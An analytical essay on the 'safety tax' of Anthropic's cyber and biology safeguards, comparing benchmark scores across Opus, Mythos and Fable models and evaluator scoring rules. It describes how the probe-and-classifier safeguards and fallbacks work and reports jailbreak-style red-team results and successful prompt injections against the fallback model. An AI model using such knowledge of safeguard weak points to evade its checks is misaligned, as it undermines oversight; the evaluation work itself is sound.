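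Opus 4.7 benefits from accepting images of up to 3.75 megapixels, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 stop at 1.15. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and menus in screenshots, the higher limit alone raised Opus 4.7's score without tools from 69.0% to 79.5%, the same as Mythos Preview's. It may also explain the surprisingly small gap of 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified. The screenshots in that test are 1920 by 1080 pixels, or about 2.1 megapixels, so Opus 4.7 probably receives them at full resolution while the other two models get a reduced version. If so, the gap on that test understates the difference in underlying ability.

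Opus 4.7 also has a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the same text can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget covers less text. The effect on BrowseComp should be small. In the worst case, the limit of 10 million tokens would cover as much text as 7.4 million tokens did with the old tokenizer. Raising the limit from 3 to 10 million improved Opus 4.7's score by only about 2 points, so losing a quarter of the budget should lower the score by less than 1 point.

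Effort matters much more. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% at low effort and 54.7% at maximum. That 11.7-point difference is larger than the 10.0-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the cyber tests at the default effort level with thinking mode off, although the models had a tool that let them stop and think between steps. It ran most of the other tests at maximum effort with thinking on.

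Testing at the default effort level could have kept Opus 4.7's CyberGym score flat even if its cyber abilities weren't weakened. Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels than Opus 4.6 did, so much of its improvement may appear only there. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it beat Opus 4.6 at maximum effort but did about equally well at lower levels. On OSWorld, however, it led at every effort level. Anthropic hasn't published CyberGym scores by effort level, so we can't tell whether the default setting hid an improvement or made little difference.

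### The revised CyberGym score

The harness has an even clearer effect on CyberGym. Opus 4.6's score rose from 66.6 in the Mythos Preview card to 73.8 at the Opus 4.7 launch, although the model was the same. Anthropic explains in a note that it had changed the harness settings to bring out the model's cyber skills better. The 7.2-point gain is nearly as large as the 9.3-point gap that remains between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

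A harness can matter more than that. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, reports a success rate of about 53% on CyberGym with the company's own agent, compared with a high of around 28% in earlier evaluations. The company sells security tools and has an interest in showing that their design matters, but Anthropic's revision makes the claim believable.

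With the old score for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 would have gained 6.5 points on CyberGym and kept 39% of Mythos Preview's improvement, not far from the 45% it kept on SWE-bench Pro. So on this benchmark, the revision creates the impression that Opus 4.7's cyber skills didn't improve. The evidence from the UK institute's network test doesn't depend on that revision.

The revised score is the better baseline if all three models ran with the new settings. But Mythos Preview's score is 83.1 both before and after the change, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it reran that model. If it didn't, the true gap may be wider than 10.0 points. Anthropic was more careful with OSWorld, where it also changed the harness. It reran Opus 4.6 and got 72.6% instead of 72.7%, which showed that the new set-up hadn't helped the older model.

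### An estimate of the missing points

A difference-in-differences calculation can roughly estimate how much of the CyberGym gap needs an explanation beyond the general difference between the models. The method compares a change where a measure applied with a change where it didn't, which cancels out influences common to both. An ordinary benchmark shows what share of Mythos Preview's gain a model like Opus 4.7 can be expected to keep. Applying that share to Mythos Preview's gain on CyberGym gives an expected score for Opus 4.7.

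expected score = P + s × (W − P)

missing points = expected score − R

On CyberGym, the predecessor scored 73.8, the withheld model 83.1 and the released model 73.1. On SWE-bench Pro, the comparison row, the released model kept 44.7% of the withheld model's gain over the predecessor. If it had kept the same share on CyberGym, it would have scored 73.8 + 0.447 × 9.3, or 78.0, which is 4.9 points above its actual score.

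| Comparison row | Share of gain kept | Expected CyberGym score | Missing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 76.0 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 45% | 78.0 | 4.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 78.6 | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88% | 82.0 | 8.9 |

The two SWE-bench rows are the most sensible comparisons, because they test work with real code and leave more room for improvement than GPQA Diamond. They suggest that about 5 of the 10 points on CyberGym are missing for some reason specific to that test. (Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% on CyberGym six weeks later, almost exactly the expected score, but it is a newer model and the match could be a coincidence.)

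Anthropic's card allows a check against a different kind of work, with five open-ended AI research tasks that include building a compiler, forecasting a time series and training a simulated four-legged robot. Opus 4.7 scored between the other two models on every task, keeping between 25% and 87% of the gain, with a median of 56%. At the median, the missing points would come to 5.9. These shares also depend on the harness. When the task was to speed up the small programs that run on AI chips, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness. With an experimental harness it achieved 427-fold, which is more than Anthropic reports for either newer model.

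Random noise in the three CyberGym scores also makes the 4.9-point figure uncertain. If the tasks are independent, this noise alone gives it a 95% range of about 2 to 8 points.

All of this assumes that Opus 4.7 would have kept the same share of the gain on CyberGym as on the comparison row if Anthropic had left its cyber skills alone. There are good reasons to doubt that, some implying that safety measures explain more of the gap and others that they explain less.

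Cyber skills may depend more on model size than ordinary programming skills do, and the Firefox test gives this idea some support. In 250 attempts each, Mythos Preview achieved full control 72.4% of the time, Opus 4.7 1.2% (three attempts) and Opus 4.6 0.8% (two attempts). Yet Opus 4.7 gained partial control in 45.2% of attempts, up from 22.8% for Opus 4.6, so it had improved at the early steps of an exploit but still almost never finished one. If finishing takes a level of ability that only the larger model has, Opus 4.7 would have kept almost none of the gain even without deliberate weakening, and the figure of 5 missing points would be too high. However, a training measure that blocked only the last steps would produce the same results.

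By contrast, the ceiling on CyberGym scores means that the expected score for Opus 4.7 should be higher than 78.0. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that some of the remaining failures come from limits of the harness, and that the test is saturated below 100%. If so, a model halfway between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in ability would score closer to Mythos Preview than to Opus 4.6.

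The attempt to reduce cyber skills may also have damaged general programming ability. If so, the 45% share on SWE-bench Pro is too low, the estimate for CyberGym is too small, and part of the SWE-bench gap is also a safety tax. Anthropic's published results neither support this nor rule it out.

### BrowseComp as a check

One way to test the method is to apply it to benchmarks that no announced safety measure was meant to affect. If the estimate measures the effect of safety training, it should find few missing points there. The next table applies the 45% share from SWE-bench Pro to the other nine rows of the comparison. A negative number means Opus 4.7 did better than expected.

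| Benchmark | Expected score | Actual score | Missing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 85.1 | 79.3 | 5.8 |
| CyberGym | 78.0 | 73.1 | 4.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (tools) | 58.4 | 54.7 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 72.8 | 69.4 | 3.4 |
| MMMLU | 91.8 | 91.5 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 86.7 | 87.6 | −0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.8 | 94.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.8 | 78.0 | −2.2 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (tools) | 88.5 | 91.0 | −2.5 |

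BrowseComp, a web search test, is missing more points than CyberGym. SWE-bench Multimodal, which is not in this table, is missing even more, at 6.9. CyberGym is near the top of the list, as expected if the reduction worked, but ordinary benchmarks vary by about as much for reasons unrelated to safety. CyberGym's missing 5 points are therefore weak evidence that the reduction had any effect.

The drop on BrowseComp is another reason not to assume that a lower score was intended. Opus 4.7 scored 4.4 points below Opus 4.6 there, a drop six times as large as on CyberGym. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.6 making better use of a large token budget. That doesn't explain the gap very well, because Opus 4.6 was already 4.3 points ahead with a limit of 1 million tokens, and both models gained just under 8 points when the limit rose to 10 million. The baseline has also changed, because Anthropic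 revised Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in February after finding unintended solutions.

Opus 4.7's scores fell further on other tests. On MRCR, which requires a model to pick out one of several similar passages in a long conversation, it scored 59.2% on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. On texts of up to a million tokens, the score fell from 78.3% to 32.2%. Anthropic gives no safety reason for these drops, and it is hard to think of one. Models often get worse at some things when developers improve them at others. The flat CyberGym score would be much stronger evidence of the effect of safety measures if CyberGym were the only benchmark on which Opus 4.7 failed to improve.

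The gap on SWE-bench Pro is 3.5 points wider than the one on CyberGym, which makes it even less likely that safety measures caused the whole CyberGym gap. Something other than a cyber measure must account for most of the SWE-bench Pro gap, unless the measure did a lot of unintended damage. The obvious explanation is that Opus 4.7 is a smaller model, which would lower its CyberGym score too. A reasonable guess for the safety tax on CyberGym is about 5 points, but it could be zero or close to 9. Anthropic's results give no reason to assume a safety tax on the other nine benchmarks in the chart.

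## Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5: the same weights with and without safeguards

### One model in two configurations

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview differ in too many ways for a precise estimate of the safety tax. A later pair of Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, avoids most of this problem because they have the same weights, and therefore the same size, training data and tokenizer. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and the public got Fable 5, with new safeguards added. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

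This makes them the clearest commercial case, because the Mythos 5 score is what Fable 5 would score without its added safeguards.

The gap between their scores shows only the tax from those added safeguards, though. Both configurations went through the same safety training, and they behave almost identically when no safeguard is triggered. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%. If the training had made the model worse at mathematics, both would have lost the same number of points and the gap would still be zero. Measuring that loss would require a version without the training. Anthropic has one, which it used to test biological and chemical risk, but none of the scores below come from it.

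### How a request reaches the weaker model

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe, which is a small detector attached to the model, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). When the probe flags something, it passes the conversation to a classifier, which is a language model trained for the purpose. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

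Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on variations that imitate jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, because those would allow the most widespread abuse. Many programming benchmarks consist of such tasks, so they may be more likely to set off false alarms.

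The safeguards cover four domains:

- cybersecurity, including work that could serve either attack or defence
- most of biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model
- the development of frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them

In its launch post, Anthropic says that it tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. It reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

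When the safeguards flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The programming interface (API) for developers blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on automatic fallback or write their own. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same benchmark, depending on the fallback setting.

The safeguard for AI development originally altered the model's capabilities while the model ran, but Anthropic had replaced it with the ordinary fallback by 11 June. The change makes measurement easier, because a tester can count fallbacks, whereas an altered model just looks like a slightly worse one. A later edition of the system card lists Anthropic's corrections up to 25 June, and none of them is to the benchmark scores.

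### The four benchmarks with both scores

Anthropic's summary table has scores for both configurations on four benchmarks. Opus 4.8 is a useful third column because it was the best public model before Fable 5 and is the model that takes over. The last column shows the share of gain kept, with Opus 4.8 as the predecessor.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Share of gain kept |
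|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 0.5 | 93% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 0.3 | 97% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 | 30% |

Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores to the safeguards and the fallback to Opus 4.8. Only the trials that fall back can produce a gap, so

safety tax = share of trials that fall back × (Mythos 5's score on those trials − the score after the handover)

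A small tax can therefore mean that the safeguards rarely fire, or that the fallback model is nearly as good as the main one.

On OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.8 scores only 1.6 points below Mythos 5. Fable 5 would have lost only about that much even if every trial had fallen back to Opus 4.8, so the zero gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is weak evidence that the safeguards did not trigger.

SWE-bench Pro is more informative because Opus 4.8 trails by 11.1 points there. If the flagged problems were typical, a loss of 0.3 points would mean about 3% of trials fell back. But Anthropic gives Fable 5's score as a whole number, so a score of 80 could be anything from 79.5 to 80.5, which allows a fallback rate of up to about 7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same reasoning gives a best guess of 7% and a maximum of about 14%. The gap on each test is two or three problems, so the tax on ordinary programming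 is close to zero and may be exactly zero.

### Benchmarks with only one score

For most other benchmarks, Anthropic reports scores for only one configuration. Mythos 5 has scores for BrowseComp, Humanity's Last Exam, CharXiv, GraphWalks and several mathematics and physics tests. Fable 5 has scores for FrontierCode, a programming test, and for Blueprint-Bench 2, in which a model draws floor plans from photographs. Several of the Fable 5 scores come from the outside companies that created the tests.

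Some of the missing Fable 5 scores are easy to fill in, such as the one for the mathematical olympiad, where the safeguards are unlikely to fire. R&D World (2026) marks some of them with an asterisk, meaning that the score effectively matches that of Mythos 5 unless a classifier fires. But one asterisk is on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many fields, and any questions about biology or chemistry could trigger the safeguards. Without tools, Mythos 5 scores 59.0 on this exam and Opus 4.8 scores 49.8. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the questions fell back to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would score about 1.8 points lower than Mythos 5.

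Safeguards can lower scores even on a test unrelated to weapons. LAB-Bench FigQA tests how well a model reads figures from biology papers, and Mythos 5 scores 88.9% without tools. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did worse because the biology classifier flagged the images, but doesn't give its score. On BioMysteryBench, another biology test, Mythos 5 scores 83.9% on one set of problems and 46.1% on a harder set, while Opus 4.8 scores 80.4% and 40%. If Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on every problem, the safety tax would be about 3.5 points on the first set and 6 on the harder one.

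In other rows, the two models' scores aren't comparable. On OfficeQA Pro, which tests number work with old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Fable 5 scored 57.9%, but the 9.2-point gap doesn't measure the safety tax because the models received the documents in different formats. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 extracted text, while Databricks, the data company that created the test, gave Fable 5 images of the pages. That change of format alone lowered Opus 4.8's score by 18 points, from 66.2% to 48.1%. Anthropic also ran Mythos 5 with its safeguard classifiers switched on, so the scores don't compare a guarded model with an unguarded one.

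The Legal Agent Benchmark scores can mislead in a similar way. Mythos 5 completed 16.9% of the tasks in the public set, and Fable 5 completed 13.3% of a different set that the benchmark's creator, Harvey, keeps private. Anthropic also used its own version of the harness, with fewer tools. The 3.6-point difference may therefore come from the different tasks and tools rather than the safeguards.

### Terminal-Bench and the cost of a handover

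Of the four paired rows, Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the only clear gap and is the only one for which Anthropic gives the fallback rate. Each configuration attempted 89 tasks five times at high effort, for 445 trials. In 93 of Fable 5's trials (20.9%), a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on its own.

Suppose that the flagged trials were a random sample and that Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it usually does. Fable 5's score would then be a weighted average of the other two:

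0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

Its actual score was 84.3. Random mixing therefore explains 1.1 points of the 3.7-point gap and leaves 2.6 points, or about 12 trials, unexplained.

Dividing the 3.7-point tax by the share of trials flagged (0.209) gives Fable 5's average loss on a flagged trial, 17.7 points. That is more than three times the 5.3 points by which Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 on the whole test.

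Harder flagged tasks could explain this, but only if they lowered Opus 4.8's success rate more than Mythos 5's. An equal drop would leave the difference between the models, and so the predicted score, unchanged. Opus 4.8 would have to trail Mythos 5 by about 18 points on the flagged trials and by only about 2 on the rest. This is plausible because the safeguards screen for cyber work, and Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is far larger on some cyber tests than on ordinary programming.

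The handover itself may also lower the score. Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished task with less time left and a plan it didn't make. If the flagged tasks were no different from the others, Opus 4.8's success rate on them would have had to fall from 82.7% to about 70% to produce Fable 5's score. Running out of time probably explains only a small part of any such drop, since Anthropic had switched to a harness that causes fewer timeouts. A handover could also help if the stronger model has already done the difficult part.

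The remaining 2.6 points could also be noise, since two runs of the same model can differ by 2 points with no change in safeguards. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, got 81% when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% using the same harness and effort level.

Separate success rates for the flagged and unflagged trials would help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic gives only the overall score. The nature of the flagged tasks seems the best guess for the cause of whatever part of the 2.6-point loss is real. Under either explanation, that part belongs to the safety tax, because the safeguards determine which tasks are flagged and cause the handover. The loss also matters commercially, since Mythos 5 beats GPT-5.5's best listed score of 83.4 by 4.6 points, but Fable 5 beats it by only 0.9.

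### The cyber benchmarks

Anthropic reports no cyber scores for Fable 5, explaining that the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber evaluation, so Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Because nearly all trials fall back to Opus 4.8, the safety tax should be close to the difference between the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

CyberGym and the Firefox test are the same kinds of test as before. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and breaks the work of exploiting them into 16 steps. A model's score is the share of steps it reaches over three attempts at each flaw. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, a model must find a flaw in open-source software without hints and begin to exploit it.

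| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz, serious memory flaw exploited | 32.4 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 80.0 | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| ExploitBench | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| Firefox, full exploit | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 |

The same safeguards lower the score by 38 points on ExploitBench and almost 80 on the Firefox test, but don't lower it on OSWorld-Verified. The classifiers fire almost every time on all of the cyber tests, so the implied gap depends on how far Opus 4.8 is behind Mythos 5. On CyberGym it isn't far behind, partly because Mythos 5 has little room left to improve. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gains partial control but rarely turns that into a working exploit, and only complete exploits count in the table.

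The scoring method also affects the gap. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 steps in a single attempt, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. These averages equal 67% and 35%, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 32.

These gaps are estimates, because Anthropic has not published Fable 5's scores on these tests with the fallback running. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Opus 4.8 would therefore take over after the stronger model had done some of the work, and the final score could be higher than Opus 4.8's own 40%. The score could also be lower, because Anthropic measured the 40% with all safeguards off, and the public version of Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. Opus 4.8 may therefore also refuse a request that falls back to it, unless Anthropic has approved the user for security work.

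ProgramBench shows how far the cyber safeguards extend into ordinary programming. The model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 166 tasks Anthropic used include small text tools and large database systems. Working out what a compiled program does is also a basic hacking technique, so the task falls in the blocked category and Anthropic reports no Fable 5 score. Mythos 5 scores 84 to 93%, depending on how many sessions it gets, and Opus 4.8 scores 79 to 88%. If Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 every time, as a chart in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* indicates, the tax is about 5 points.

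### When a request is blocked outright

All of these estimates assume that Opus 4.8 takes over. If the system blocks the request instead, the trial normally scores zero, and the formula becomes

safety tax = share of trials blocked × Mythos 5's score on those trials

If Mythos 5 does as well on the flagged tasks as on the others, blocking the same 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench would lower the score to about 69.6 and raise the tax from 3.7 points to 18.4. On CyberGym, the tax would rise from 5.7 points to almost 84. The Firefox result would hardly change, because Opus 4.8 solves so little of that test.

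For its launch post, Anthropic ran a set of cyber evaluations in blocking mode, and the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, as intended to prevent misuse. But blocking is the API's default, so a tester who keeps the default settings could measure a tax several times larger than one who turns on the fallback.

For security work, Fable 5 can be less useful than the older Opus 4.8. In another internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded on 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8, with access through its verification programme, for legitimate work that Fable 5's safeguards would stop.

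Most users should see a much smaller loss than the one in the cyber rows. If fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback, and each of those loses the same 18 points as a flagged trial on Terminal-Bench, the average loss is less than 1 point. This estimate is rough, because a session isn't a benchmark trial and the losses are very unevenly spread. A biologist or a security engineer may trigger a safeguard every day, while someone who writes marketing copy may never do so.

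### The September versions

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. TechSpot reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the test. This 5.1-point gap is wider than the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, even though the web post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the new safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The tests differ, so the tax may not have grown. But cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, and each fallback lowers the score more as the main model improves. Anthropic says that the new pair matches or exceeds Mythos 5's cyber performance across its internal tests, so the gaps between the versions with and without safeguards have probably not narrowed on those tests.

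The fallback also weakens security. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file for a model to find and follow. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, 29 such attacks succeeded, 21 of them against the fallback model, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

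## How outside evaluators scored Fable 5: refusals, fallbacks and blended scores

Outside evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't repeat Anthropic's comparison of it with Fable 5. Whenever Fable 5's safeguards stopped a task, the evaluators had to decide how to score it. That decision changed some results by a fraction of a point and others by almost 40 points.

### Three scoring rules

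A strict score counts every flagged task as a failure. A blended score uses the fallback model's answer for those tasks. A solo score leaves them out and covers only the tasks the main model finished by itself.

Let f be the share of tasks that the safeguards flag, a the main model's success rate on the other tasks, and b the fallback model's success rate on the flagged ones. Then

- strict score = (1 − f) × a
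- blended score = (1 − f) × a + f × b
- solo score = a

The strict score measures what a developer gets from the API by default. The blended score measures the performance of the whole system, which matches what people get in Anthropic's apps. Anthropic (2026) says users can't turn the fallback off in some interfaces. The solo score comes closest to measuring what the model itself can do, but only on tasks the safeguards let through.

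Those tasks aren't a random sample. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 refuses less often when the work involves model organisms, building data pipelines, or genomics without interpretation. A solo score in biology would mostly cover that kind of work. Some refusals came well into an analysis, after the model had opened the data. A strict score gives no credit for the work done before the refusal, and a developer without a fallback may lose that work.

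Leaving out a few tasks can change which model wins. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0, but Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting the refusals as zeros lowers Fable 5's score to 90.3 and puts Opus 4.8 ahead, provided Opus 4.8 did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

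### Vals AI's two sets of scores

Vals AI, a company that tests models on legal, financial, programming and academic tasks, met so many refusals on biology and cyber questions that it ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the most affected tests as Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, and the general knowledge tests MMLU Pro and MMMU. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives strict scores for GPQA Diamond and for the Vals Index, the company's overall measure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both strict scores and scores with fallbacks for the September model, using Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallbacks.

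| Model | Benchmark | Blended score | Strict score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 | 0.22 |
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 | 37.62 |
| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 | 1.02 |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 5.99 |
| Fable 5.1 | Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 | 0.96 |
| Fable 5.1 | Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 | 0.84 |
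| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 | 12.21 |

(The index has changed since June, and Vals AI now lists Fable 5 at 66.54%, so the two index rows don't mean that Fable 5.1 is the weaker model.)

The difference between a blended and a strict score is f × b, the share of all tasks that the fallback model got right. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 answered 37.6% of all the questions correctly in Fable 5's place. It presumably got some of the flagged questions wrong, so the safeguards must have flagged more than 37.6%. If Opus 4.8 was right 93% of the time, they flagged about 40%, or 80 of the 198 questions. That is a lot, but the test covers biology, chemistry and physics, and the safeguards cover most of biology and chemistry.

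Fable 5 fell from second place on GPQA Diamond to 94th under the strict score. With the fallback, the safeguards barely lowered its score, because the best models all score around 94% and it hardly matters which of them answers. The safety tax on this test is therefore about 38 points for a user without a fallback and close to zero for a user with one.

Almost none of this shows up in the Vals Index. An index is a weighted average, so a drop on one test lowers it by the size of the drop times the test's weight. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, the drop on GPQA Diamond would lower the index by 3.8 points. The Vals Index fell by only 0.22, so GPQA Diamond can't make up more than 0.6% of it and is presumably not in it at all. A chemist could therefore choose Fable 5 because it ranks first in the index, then find that the API refuses much of their work.

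The Fable 5.1 results are more useful because Vals AI also reports how many tasks involved a fallback, which was 23 of 267 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores correspond to 227 successes with the fallback and 211 without, so the fallback models completed 16 of those 23 tasks (70%) and Fable 5.1 completed 211 of the other 244 (86%).

The 70% matches the rate that Anthropic's scores implied for Opus 4.8 on Fable 5's flagged trials, assuming those trials were no harder than the others. But Vals AI's figure comes from a later model with different fallbacks, and with only 23 tasks, its standard error is about 10 points. We also can't tell from it whether the flagged tasks were harder or the handover went badly.

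The three rules differ most on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). The safeguards flagged 195 of the 262 tasks, and the fallback models solved 32 of those, or 16%. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the remaining 67, or 42%. Its strict score is 11%, its blended score 23% and its solo score 42%. If the 67 tasks were typical, the model would score about 42% without safeguards, and the blended score would include a tax of 19 points. But tasks that look nothing like hacking may also be easier, in which case the tax is smaller. Running Opus 5 alone on both groups would help show how much easier the 67 are.

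None of these scores can be safely compared with Anthropic's. Although both allowed the fallback, Vals AI got 80.5% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at maximum effort, and Anthropic got 84.3% at high effort. Subtracting Vals AI's score from Anthropic's 88.0% for Mythos 5 would give a gap of 7.5 points, about twice the 3.7 that Anthropic found when it ran both configurations itself.

### How often the safeguards fire

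Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with access from Anthropic. The model scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, which put it first and about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. It fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions.

The company published only the blended score. As a rough guess, if Opus 4.8 earned about 65% of the available points on the flagged tasks, a strict score would be about 5 points lower, and Fable 5 would no longer lead GPT-5.5. The guess is rough partly because the index assigns weights to whole tests rather than to individual tasks.

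On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points in Anthropic's own test without tools, so the safety tax from these fallbacks should be about 0.8 points. A strict score would be about 4 points below the blended one. The tax could be larger if Mythos 5's lead is wider in biology and chemistry than in other subjects.

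A fallback rate of 8% seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The two figures count different things, but that difference alone should make the session rate higher. A session is one person's stretch of work with the model and can contain many requests, each of which could trigger a safeguard, while a benchmark task may be a single question.

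The more likely explanation is the mix of subjects. In a hypothetical example, the safeguards flag 95% of the work in the guarded domains and 1% of everything else. If 3% of sessions are in a guarded domain, 3.8% of sessions trigger a fallback. If 8% of benchmark tasks are in one, 8.5% of tasks do, with the same safeguards. The actual fallback rates also vary with the subject. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 fell back on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The rate on Humanity's Last Exam was 9%. Most people probably use the model for something closer to office work than to graduate-level chemistry, so the figures for sessions and for benchmark tasks can both be right.

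For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports an index score of 66 and says that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%, which is a share of tasks. Science questions usually take fewer tokens than long programming tasks, so 8% of the tasks could easily account for 4% of the tokens. Also, if a model falls back halfway through a task, only the second half counts towards the fallback's share of tokens. The safeguards may have become more precise by September, but we can't tell from these two percentages.

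### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that professionals had already completed, in 55 fields that include law and manufacturing. The agent works on a remote computer for up to five hours, using both desktop programs and typed commands, and scripts check most of the results. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the public tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, both with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% with OpenAI's Codex.

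The 22.0% is a blended score that combines tasks Fable 5 handled alone, where the pass rate was 22.8%, with tasks switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, where it was 17.6%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and that the safeguards switched models after labelling science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% average to 22.0% only if about 15% of the tasks were diverted. If 35% were diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%. The 35% may come from a different set of tasks or runs.

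The tax is small either way. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the fallback lowered its score by 0.8 points at a diversion rate of 15% and by 1.8 points at 35%. Both are smaller than the sampling error on a test with about 150 tasks, which is roughly 3 points.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% on the tasks it handled alone with 23.8% for GPT-5.5, apparently on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set, so the tasks that the safeguards left to Fable 5 seem to be about as hard as the average. That makes the solo score more believable here than on SRE Bench. It also means that the fallback probably isn't why Fable 5 trails GPT-5.5.

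There is also no sign that the handover hurt performance. Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks it took over, slightly more than the 15.8% it passed when it did everything itself. Fable 5's earlier work may have helped, or the diverted tasks may have suited Opus 4.8.

An evaluator could easily miss the switch to Opus 4.8, because Claude Code records it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Someone who didn't search the logs would unknowingly publish a blended score as Fable 5's own.

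A blended score can also include the effects of faults unrelated to safety. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tests how well a model directs a group of helper models, and ran Fable 5 with an automatic fallback. Fable 5 fell back 124 times, mostly in one scenario about network security. That scenario also had a software fault that made the run hang, whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 was in charge. To get a result, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 directly with a time limit, and it completed one of six rounds. This result counts towards Fable 5's score, although it came from another model under different conditions.

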